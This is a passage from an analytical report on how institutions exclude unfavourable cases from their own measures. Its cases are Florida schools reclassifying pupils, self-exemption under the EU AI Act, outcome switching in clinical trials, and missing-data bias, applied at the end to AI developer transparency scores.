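Researchers can correct for this. The dementia study used public data for each practice and put the excepted patients back in the denominator, because they could still end up in hospital. The blood pressure study also counted everyone on a practice's disease register. Like zero-scoring, restoring excepted patients penalises doctors whose exceptions are proper. It is possible only because the scheme records how many patients each practice excluded, and nobody keeps an equivalent count of employers in New York.

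### Florida schools and pupils with disabilities

When a government judges schools by their average test results, a school can raise its average by excluding its weakest pupils. In Florida, schools could do this by classifying pupils as disabled, because pupils in certain special-education categories did not count towards the school's results.

Economists Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, studied what happened after the state introduced its Comprehensive Assessment Test in 1996. They used confidential records from six large counties, with data on as many as 4.1 million students according to *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary. Their method, student fixed effects, follows individual pupils over time and removes the influence of any lasting trait, such as a disability present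 from birth, that could otherwise explain why only some pupils end up in special education. They also allowed for long-term trends, since the use of special education might have been growing anyway.

After testing began, schools reclassified pupils from low-income families and pupils with poor past results as disabled at higher rates. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but this does not by itself mean that a large share of pupils were reclassified.

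The increase in reclassification was concentrated in low-income schools on the margin of failing the state's standard, which had a stronger incentive to exclude weak pupils. A new test could also lead to more reclassification by revealing learning difficulties that teachers had overlooked, but this would not by itself explain the concentration, because a pupil's disability does not depend on how close the school is to failing. In the version that Figlio and Getzler (2006) published later, high-poverty schools were also more likely than affluent ones to reclassify low achievers. Some of the individual diagnoses may still have been right, because the study measures a change in the overall pattern and cannot identify which pupils the schools misclassified.

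Under later rules, a school with one F grade risked losing pupils and their state funding if it got a second, because its pupils could then take vouchers to other schools. But another Florida programme then offered vouchers to every special-education pupil in the state's public schools. A school that labelled a pupil as disabled now risked losing the pupil and the money, so it had a reason not to use the label merely to protect its grade.

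### Self-exemption under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a similar power to companies that sell AI systems. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, and Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 6(3), a provider may still decide that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

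The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
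- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

These conditions leave room for interpretation, much like New York's test of whether software "substantially assists" a decision. A provider could describe a tool that shortlists job applicants as preparatory because a manager makes the final choice. The Act largely rules out that argument, because an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work, and many tools that rank applicants do this.

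A provider that exempts its system must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask for it. The European Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems to reduce paperwork, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments kept it. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, they call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

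The amendment shortens the entry by deleting two of the details that a provider had to register, including a short summary of its grounds for the exemption. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, but its reasoning now stays in its own files unless an authority requests it. A journalist or competitor will be able to see that a company called its system preparatory, but not the company's reasons for doing so.

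No one can yet measure how providers use the exemption, because Article 6 does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules will not cover most systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, so the first entries may not be representative. The register will also omit any system that its provider decides is outside Annex III, since the duty to register applies only to systems on that list. Authorities will still have a list of self-declared exemptions to check, which New York's department has never had.

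### What keeps exemptions modest?

| Who decides | Gain from one exemption | What others can see | Record of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York employers | No audit and no public results | Usually nothing | None required |
| UK family doctors | One patient fewer in the denominator | Exceptions at each practice | Refusals noted in medical records |
| Florida schools | One weak result fewer, which may decide whether a school passes | The pupil's placement in special education | A disability category |
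| EU providers, from December 2027 | Release from the high-risk duties | An entry in the EU database | A written assessment, available to authorities |

Florida provides the best evidence that the size of the reward matters. Its schools had the same testing regime and could use the same categories, yet reclassification rose most where a few pupils could make the difference between passing and failing. For a doctor who meets a target for 80 of 100 patients, one more exception raises the reported rate by only 0.8 points. A doctor would need many false exceptions to gain much, which might attract attention.

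The effect of visibility is harder to isolate because the employers and the doctors differ in many other ways. Employers may be no less honest than doctors. But if a doctor makes too many exceptions, a health authority can compare the practice with its neighbours, and researchers can recalculate its results. Nobody can do either for an employer that decides, without telling anyone, that the law does not apply to it.

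Recording a reason did not prevent misuse in Florida, where every reclassified pupil received an official disability category. A record helps only if someone is willing and able to question it, and a school's judgement about a child's learning difficulties is hard for outsiders to challenge. A patient's refusal is easier to check because the patient can confirm it. Another option is to make exemptions costly, as Florida did when it offered vouchers to pupils in special education, but schools that classify pupils correctly also bear the cost.

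A developer's "not applicable" answer to one FMTI indicator is somewhat like a doctor's exception. It affects a single point and appears in the company's published report, although the reason is often harder to check than a patient's refusal. The company that declined to take part in 2025 because it did not view itself as an AI developer was more like a New York employer exempting itself.

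## What have clinical trials shown about outcome switching?

The best evidence on how often people choose which results to report after seeing them comes from medicine. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and measure how the groups fare. They normally have to write down beforehand what they will measure, so anyone who obtains the plan can compare it with the published article.

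An outcome is anything researchers compare between the groups in a trial, such as deaths within a year or a pain score after six weeks. The primary outcome is the main test of the treatment, and researchers usually use it to calculate how many patients they need. The rest are secondary outcomes. A protocol is the full written plan for a trial. A trial registry is a public database where researchers enter a summary of the plan, including the outcomes, and each version of the entry is dated.

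Outcome switching means changing a trial's planned outcomes without telling the reader. Researchers may drop a planned outcome, add a new one, demote a primary outcome to a secondary one, or measure at six months what they had planned to measure at three. The change itself may be sensible, for instance if a measurement turns out to be impractical.

### Why choosing afterwards produces false positives

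Researchers conventionally call a difference between groups statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a trial measures one outcome, a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. With n independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. About half of false positives make the treatment look harmful, so the chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

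| Outcomes tested | At least one significant | At least one significant in the treatment's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 39.7% |

Suppose researchers test a useless drug on ten outcomes, find one significant benefit, and present it as the primary outcome. A reader who sees only that test will think a fluke in the drug's favour had a 2.5% chance of occurring, when the chance of at least one such fluke across the ten outcomes was 22.4%. The reader could have allowed for the other nine tests if the researchers had reported them. If the researchers had named the primary outcome in advance, the chance of a fluke on that outcome would have stayed at 2.5%, however many others they measured.

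As with repeated tests of an AI model, the true percentages are lower when results are related, as pain and sleep often are. But researchers can often define one outcome in several ways or measure it at several times, so they may have far more than ten results to choose from.

### Comparing protocols with publications

Measuring outcome switching directly requires the trials' original plans. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with the articles published from them, covering 3,736 outcomes. The protocols came from the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark, which had approved 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995, including these 102.

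In 51 of the 82 trials with an identifiable primary outcome (62%), the researchers had dropped, added or changed at least one primary outcome, and none of their articles acknowledged it. In the typical trial, half of the outcomes on benefits and 65% of those on harms were reported in too little detail to combine with results from other studies.

The odds that researchers fully reported an outcome on benefits were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. An example would be fully reporting 71% of significant results and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high, but only 18 trials had enough variation to be included in that estimate, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.8 and 12.

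The changes to primary outcomes were more evenly split. They favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, went both ways in 11, and were unclear in ten. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might favour a non-significant result if, for instance, a significant one showed the comparison treatment to be better, or if the aim was to show that two treatments work equally well. Some protocols were also too vague to follow. The study is strong evidence that undeclared changes were common, but much weaker evidence that researchers made them to get a better result.

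The team also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although their protocols and articles clearly showed otherwise. Some may have forgotten, since the trials were several years old, but the answers suggest that questionnaires can be an unreliable way to find out what is missing. Researchers who explained their omissions most often said that the result was not significant, it was clinically unimportant, or the journal lacked space. The same three reasons were among the most common in *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, another survey of trial authors.

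### Registration becomes a condition of publication

Few people can search an ethics committee's files, and registries were meant to solve this problem. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members' journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results, but the government has rarely enforced it. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that uncollected fines had passed $5 billion by 2022.

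In addition, 585 journals endorse a reporting guideline, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). It asks authors to report every planned primary and secondary outcome, and to declare and explain any change they made after the trial began.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2015 systematic review of 27 studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. Eight studies also examined the effect on statistical significance and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought the true share was probably higher, because often nobody outside the trial could see all the results. All but one of the studies included trials that began before the editors' rule took effect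 in 2005, so the review provides little evidence about whether registration works.

### COMPare: checking trials as they appeared

Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. The team looked for a public protocol dated before each trial started. They found one for only 29 of the 67 trials, and used the last pre-trial registry entry for the rest. At least three people checked each trial, a process that took one to seven hours.

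The team followed CONSORT in counting a declared change as correct reporting, without judging the authors' reasons for it. The results therefore measure undisclosed changes, and authors could have avoided every discrepancy by declaring the change in a sentence or table in the article.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
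|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also added new outcomes, declaring only 13.7% of them as new and leaving 365 undeclared. With about 14 planned outcomes per trial, the formula above gives a 51% chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes are independent, even without counting the added ones.

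COMPare found at least one discrepancy that called for a correction in 58 trials (87%). A single missing secondary outcome was enough to count, so these trials were not necessarily all misleading. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome, which is a more serious fault. COMPare did not measure whether the changes favoured significant results, so it cannot show why authors made them.

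### How editors and researchers defended themselves

For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter listing the discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days, while giving readers only two weeks to submit them. Only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction, which covered the outcome reporting of one trial.

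Some editors rejected the CONSORT standard. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Its editors and *JAMA*'s said that articles lack the space to report every planned outcome. Yet across the five journals, authors left out 367 planned secondary outcomes and added almost as many undeclared new ones, so a lack of space cannot be the whole explanation. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, but doing so takes several hours per article.

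Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT permits any change that the authors disclose. The editors also called registry entries vague and out of date, and preferred to check articles against protocols. That may be a sound way for an editor to work, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before its start, so no outsider could repeat the check. When Goldacre and colleagues asked for a protocol that the trial's authors had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, which it said it had already planned to do.

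In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyse how 20 teams of trial researchers responded to the 23 published letters. Several teams defended their good faith or their effort instead of the reporting. One wrote that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had worked on their trial for almost a decade. Others said that they had not meant to manipulate anything, that the main result was unaffected, or that the missing outcomes would appear in a later article.

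One of the more serious defences came from a team that had compared treatments for high blood pressure. It said it had listed all its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Before then, researchers cannot easily pick the outcome that makes a drug look good, so the argument has some statistical merit. But readers have to trust that nobody had already seen the results by treatment group. The team had also registered different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched its protocol from June.

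Another team objected to how COMPare counted outcomes. The team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared new ones. Repeated measurements of the same symptom are closely related, so the total of 365 somewhat overstates how much new material authors added. Counting time points is still reasonable, because a researcher can choose to report the month at which a drug happened to look best.

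The fullest account of these disputes comes from Goldacre and colleagues, who are a party to them. But they published their coding of every outcome while the project was running, and many readers had a strong motive to find mistakes. Critics found two errors among the 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of alleged errors in the coding of one trial, and at least one of the objections rested on a confusion between the fourth week of treatment and the fourth week after it ended.

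### What regulators knew about antidepressants

A registry entry shows what researchers planned but often not what they found. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both for drugs that companies want to sell in the United States. Companies must send the agency their protocols before the trials start and the results of every trial afterwards, including those that failed.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Turner and colleagues, used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.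 As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) to be positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and presenting negative trials as positive raised it from 73% to 94%, so the two practices contributed about equally.

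The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit.

Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence on the direction of the bias, because its comparison covers what the companies found as well as what they planned. It does not establish whether companies withheld unfavorable results or journals rejected them.

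### Do journals cause the switching?

*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed authors about 893 trials published in 18 prominent journals. Only 258 replied. Eight of them (3%) said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, and only two of those requests were for a real change.

Reviewers or editors much more often asked for analyses that were not in the original manuscript. They asked 94 of the authors (36%), and 83 agreed, often to avoid rejection. In 72 of the 94 cases, the published article did not indicate that the analyses were unplanned. Requests from journals therefore probably explain some of the undeclared additions that COMPare found, but few of the changes to primary outcomes. The survey covers only trials that the journals accepted, so it can't show how many negative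 trials they rejected.

### How much does switching distort medical reviews?

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the trials of a treatment. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' results into one estimate. If researchers omit an outcome from their article because the result was disappointing, that trial drops out of the calculation and the estimate becomes too favourable.

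In *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials*, a project known as ORBIT, Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010) looked for this bias in 283 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation highly regarded for such work. They chose one main outcome for each review and examined every trial that had not fully reported it. They judged from the trial's article whether the researchers had probably measured the outcome and left it out because the result was not significant. For example, if a trial of a fertility treatment reported pregnancies but not births, they would consider whether the researchers had probably counted births too.

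A third of the reviews (96) included at least one trial strongly suspected of omitting results. The team estimated how far the suspected omissions could have changed the reviews' findings. Of 42 meta-analyses with a significant result, eight (19%) were no longer significant after correcting for the omissions, and 11 (26%) would have overstated the treatment's effect by a fifth or more. Only 7% of all the reviews had mentioned the problem.

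Both steps involve some guesswork. The correction used the largest bias that the suspected omissions could produce, so eight of 42 is close to a worst case. Kirkham and colleagues tested their suspicions by writing to researchers whose articles left it unclear whether they had measured or analysed the outcome, and got usable answers on 62 trials. They had flagged seven of the eight trials whose researchers admitted biased reporting. But they had also flagged 11 trials whose researchers gave an innocent explanation, so the answers confirmed only seven of 18 suspicions. Some of the innocent explanations may be wrong, since many of the Danish researchers denied omissions that were plain from their own protocols.

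ORBIT therefore shows that selective reporting could overturn a substantial minority of medical conclusions, but it does not prove that this happened in any particular review.

### Did registration make positive results rarer?

If researchers used to pick whichever outcome looked best, fewer trials should succeed when researchers have to name the outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

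Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to call that outcome primary, the success rate would have been between 48% and 56%, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve. That is close to the earlier 57%, as one would expect if many of the earlier successes came from this freedom to choose.

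Kaplan and Irvin rightly do not claim that registration caused the fall. Registration began for all the trials at the same time, around 2000, so anything else that changed then could be responsible. They could rule out some alternatives. For instance, trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs did not face tougher comparisons. But better general care for heart patients, which leaves a new drug less room to help, could still explain the fall, as could the institute's closer involvement in designing the later trials.

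Their list of trials suggests another explanation, which is that the later trials measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, while all but four of the later trials used deaths or serious illness as the primary outcome. A drug can usually lower blood pressure more easily than it can prevent deaths. Very large trials also often fail in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 of 120 such trials had a significant primary result in favour of the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the early articles with the trin protocols, so there is no direct evidence that the early researchers switched outcomes.

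### Has switching declined?

Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Researchers had published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) in agreement with the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the average effect by about 21%, down from 32%, and the team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

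The older reporting practices persisted in the publication of two trials of desvenlafaxine, one of the four drugs. The FDA judged that both trials had failed, but the published article combined them and used a different method to account for dropouts, which produced a significant result for the abstract. The article first reported the separate failures on the fifth page of the results.

New laws and registries may explain much of the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity had also made companies in this field unusually cautious. Results from other fields are less encouraging. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) examined 101 trials published between March 2018 and March 2021. Researchers had switched a primary outcome in 23 of them and disclosed none of the switches. In 16 cases it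 was clear whether the switch favoured a significant result, and in six of these it did. Almost half of the 101 trials were registered only after they had begun. Late registration is weak evidence that the outcomes were planned in advance, because the researchers may already have seen some of the data.

The figures for COVID-19 drugs are worse. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 251 trials reported by the end of May 2021. In 104, or 49% of those the team could assess, the reported primary outcome differed from the registered one. Authors disclosed the change in 16 of the 104. Many changes may have been sensible, since researchers who planned trials early in the pandemic knew little about the disease, but they could easily have explained this in the article.

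These percentages do not form a trend, because Kapp and colleagues counted any change in the timing or measurement of a primary outcome, whereas COMPare's 19% covers only trials that omitted one entirely. Trials from an emergency also may not resemble others. In all the studies, authors rarely admitted a change. None of the Danish researchers did so in the 1990s, when the plans were in private files, and few authors did in 2021, even though anyone could look up the registry entry.

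## How do missing data bias a result?

When researchers leave an outcome out of an article, readers lose a whole result. Trials also lose individual patients, who may move away, stop the treatment or miss their final visit, so researchers have to work with the patients who remain. Anyone who averages only the available answers has the same problem, including someone scoring an AI developer's half-completed report. The size of the error depends on how many values are missing and how much they differ from the rest.

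### Three ways for a value to go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians have since sorted missing data into three cases, which a trial of a blood pressure drug can illustrate.

- Missing completely at random: the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the patient. A monitor's battery runs out, and the clinic loses an afternoon's readings.
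- Missing at random: the chance depends only on facts that the researchers have recorded. Younger patients skip more visits, but the researchers know everyone's age, and among patients of the same age, those who skip have the same blood pressure on average as those who attend.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose records look alike. Patients whose blood pressure has risen sharply feel too ill to attend, and nothing else in their records sets them apart.

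The name "missing at random" is confusing, because the missing values can differ a great deal from the others. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate this with simulated blood pressures. Among people without heart disease, the young averaged 110 and the elderly 120, but 80% of the young people's readings were missing, compared with 20% of the elderly people's. If the two groups are the same size, the available readings average 118 instead of the true 115. An analyst who knows everyone's age can correct the error by averaging each group separately and then combining the two averages.

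That correction fails when data are missing not at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of doctors who are more likely to weigh patients who look overweight. Even among patients of the same age and medical history, those without a recorded weight will tend to be lighter, so grouping patients by what the records contain does not remove the difference.

### How far off is a reported average?

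Let q be the share of values that are missing, R the average of the reported values and M the average of the missing ones. The true average T combines the two in proportion:

T = (1 − q)R + qM

Subtracting T from R gives the bias of the reported average:

bias = R − T = q(R − M)

The bias in an average of only the reported values is the share of values missing times the difference between the reported and missing averages. Suppose 30% of the values are missing, the reported values average 0.8 and the missing ones average 0.4. The true average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the bias is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12.

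With the same difference of 0.4, the bias would be 0.02 if 5% of the values were missing and 0.24 if 60% were. If the missing values averaged 0.8 like the observed ones, there would be no bias, however many were missing. A larger sample does not reduce the bias. A survey of a million people with 30% missing and the same difference would still be off by 0.12, even with a tiny margin of error. The earlier formula for leaving out one weak item, (m − x)/(n − 1), is the special case in which one value out of n is missing.

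A trial compares two groups, so its bias is the difference between two such terms:

bias in the comparison = q₁(R₁ − M₁) − q₂(R₂ − M₂)

If both groups lose the same share of patients, and the missing patients differ from the rest by the same amount, the errors cancel when the groups are compared. If the treated group loses 30% of its patients and the comparison group loses 10%, the errors no longer cancel. When higher scores are better and the missing patients in each group would have scored 0.4 lower on average than the rest, the treated group's average is too high by 0.12 and the comparison group's by 0.04, so the treatment looks 0.08 better than it is. Similarly, two developers can be ranked correctly even when both scores are too high, as long as they withhold similar amounts of similarly weak material.

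### Bounds that need no assumption

Nobody can calculate the bias without knowing M. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, M cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1, so the true average must satisfy

(1 − q)R ≤ T ≤ (1 − q)R + q

In the example, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the upper bound is 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. The range always has width q, the share missing. The economist Charles Manski derived these bounds. In *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022), he recommends reporting such a range when there is no credible basis for guessing the missing values.

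The true average could be as much as 0.24 lower than the reported 0.8, but at most 0.06 higher. When the reported results are good, missing values can lower the average much more than they can raise it.

An assumption about the missing values can narrow the range. If they are no better on average than the reported ones, the upper bound falls to 0.80. If the two averages are equal, the range shrinks to 0.80 alone. But a stronger assumption makes the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2003) calls the law of decreasing credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*.

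### Why the reported data cannot settle the matter

The available data can sometimes show that values are not missing completely at random, as when young patients miss more visits and also have lower blood pressure. But the data cannot distinguish "at random" from "not at random", because the difference depends on the missing values. In the example, the analyst sees reported values that average 0.8 and blanks for the other 30%, whether the missing values average 0.8 or 0.4.

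Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any statistical model in which the chance of a gap depends on the missing value, there is another that treats the data as missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well. The original fitted model has two parts. One describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and the other predicts the missing values from the observed ones. The counterpart keeps the first part but replaces the second with the predictions that would hold if the data were missing at random. The fit stays the same because it depends only on the first part, but the two models generally predict different missing values. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the gaps are harmless.

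The judgement is harder when several items are missing at once, and a developer's report can have dozens of gaps. According to *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*, "missing at random" is then a more demanding assumption than researchers generally appreciate, and it is difficult to assess from knowledge of the subject.

Evidence from outside the dataset can help show how missing data bias a result. *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (Akl, Briel and colleagues) cites a study in which researchers traced patients who had disappeared from HIV treatment programmes in Africa. Those patients had five times the death rate of patients who stayed. The reason for leaving is also a clue, since a patient who moved house has probably done better than one the researchers removed for "failure to improve".

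### Nobody leaves the denominator

Researchers can avoid part of the problem through intention-to-treat analysis. This counts each patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped the treatment or never started it, so all patients stay in the denominator. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients who followed the trial plan.

Suppose a useless drug causes nausea. In a trial, 100 patients take the drug and 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. Nausea makes 20 patients stop taking the drug. They tend to be the frailest, and only five of them recover. A per-protocol analysis excludes these 20, which gives a recovery rate of 56% on the drug (45 of 80) and 50% on the placebo. An intention-to-treat analysis includes them and gives 50% for both groups. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a guide for reviewers, prefers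 intention-to-treat analysis because it preserves the balance between groups that randomisation created.

The rule prevents researchers from choosing which patients to count, but it does not fill in missing outcomes. If the twenty patients also stopped answering the telephone, the denominator would still be 100, but the researchers would not know how many of the twenty had recovered. They would have to trace those patients or make an assumption about their outcomes.

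### What happens when trials exclude patients

*The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) examined 167 trials of treatments for osteoarthritis of the hip or knee. Only 39 trials (23%) had clearly analysed every patient. In trials that excluded patients, the share excluded ranged from 0.1% to 40%, with a median of 7.2%.

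On average, trials with exclusions reported a reduction in pain 0.13 standard deviations larger than trials without them. This difference is between a quarter and a half of the typical benefit of an osteoarthritis treatment. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 larger to 0.04 smaller, so chance could explain the difference. The results also varied widely between the 14 meta-analyses the trials came from. Trials with exclusions were significantly more favourable to the treatment in four meta-analyses and significantly less favourable in one. Nüesch and colleagues concluded that the direction of the bias is unpredictable in any particular case, as the formula for two groups would suggest.

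The team then repeated each meta-analysis using only the trials that had kept every participant. Six of the 11 meta-analyses that had shown a significant benefit no longer did. Part of the reason is that far fewer trials remained, with the median falling from 11 per meta-analysis to two. But the estimated benefit also shrank in ten of the 14 meta-analyses, which having fewer trials would not tend to cause.

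These comparisons are between different trials, and researchers who exclude patients may also run worse trials in other ways. Restoring the excluded patients to the same trials is a better test. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a project that did this for 133 cancer trials, recovering data on about 1,800 patients. The original researchers had often excluded more patients from the group receiving the experimental treatment. These exclusions favoured that treatment, though usually only slightly. In soft tissue sarcoma, for example, chemotherapy appeared to lower the death rate by 15% without the excluded patients and by 10% with them.

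### How many results survive the missing patients?

In the LOST-IT study, Akl and colleagues examined 235 trials published between 2005 and 2007 in the same five journals that COMPare later checked. Each trial had shown a significant effect on a yes-or-no outcome that matters to patients, such as death. In 191 of them, the researchers reported losing track of some patients, with a median loss of 6%. Akl and colleagues could not recover the missing patients' outcomes, so they calculated what the trials' results would be under different assumptions about those outcomes.

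In 160 of those trials, the result was significant when the team ignored the patients lost to follow-up. The team then assumed that the lost patients had the bad outcome more often than the others in their group.

| Rate among lost patients in the treatment group, relative to those followed | Rate among lost patients in the comparison group, relative to those followed | Trials no longer significant |
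|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | The same | 7% |
| 2 times | The same | 15% |
| 3 times | The same | 26% |
| 5 times | The same | 33% |
| 5 times | 3 times | 9% |
| 5 times | 5 times | Under 1% |

Losing 6% of patients can overturn a trial's result because bad outcomes are often rare. In the median trial, researchers lost track of about one patient for every four who had the outcome. The errors almost cancel when lost patients fare equally badly in both groups (bottom row).

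The often-quoted figure of a third rests on the strong assumption that the fivefold rate from the African HIV programmes applies only to the treatment group. Akl and colleagues consider this plausible, but they have no evidence that it happened in any of these trials, and a milder imbalance would overturn many fewer results. In the worst case, which is the trial equivalent of an assumption-free bound, every lost patient in the treatment group had the bad outcome and none in the comparison group did. Under that assumption, 58% of the trials would lose significance.

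The risk of bias is smaller when researchers lose track of fewer patients. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* applied a similar method to 117 trials published between 2014 and 2018, with a median loss of 2%. Assuming a threefold event rate among patients lost from the treatment group alone overturned 16% of the results, compared with 26% in LOST-IT. The heart trials may also differ from the LOST-IT trials in other ways, but the formula predicts that fewer results will be overturned when losses are lower.

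### When is a blank item a missing value?

Whether a blank counts as missing data depends on what the score is supposed to measure. For a disclosure score such as the FMTI, a blank is data, because it records that the developer did not disclose the information. If a reader uses the same score to judge how the developer behaves, the blank is missing data, because the item has an answer that the reader does not know. A truly inapplicable item has no answer, so no data are missing.

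Each of the three rules for scoring "not applicable" answers amounts to an assumption about hidden values. In the earlier example, a developer satisfied 40 of 100 items and declared 20 inapplicable. If all 20 have answers, its true score lies between 40 and 60. Scoring the 20 items as zero gives 40, and giving them full credit gives 60. Excluding them gives 50, which is right only if the developer satisfies half of the 20 hidden items, as it does with the 80 visible ones.

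Sometimes we can infer almost nothing about the missing answers from the reported ones. In the 2025 FMTI, four of the thirteen companies published risk tests at release. They must have run those tests to publish them, so the testing rate among reporters is 100%. The other nine may or may not have run tests, so the rate among all thirteen could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

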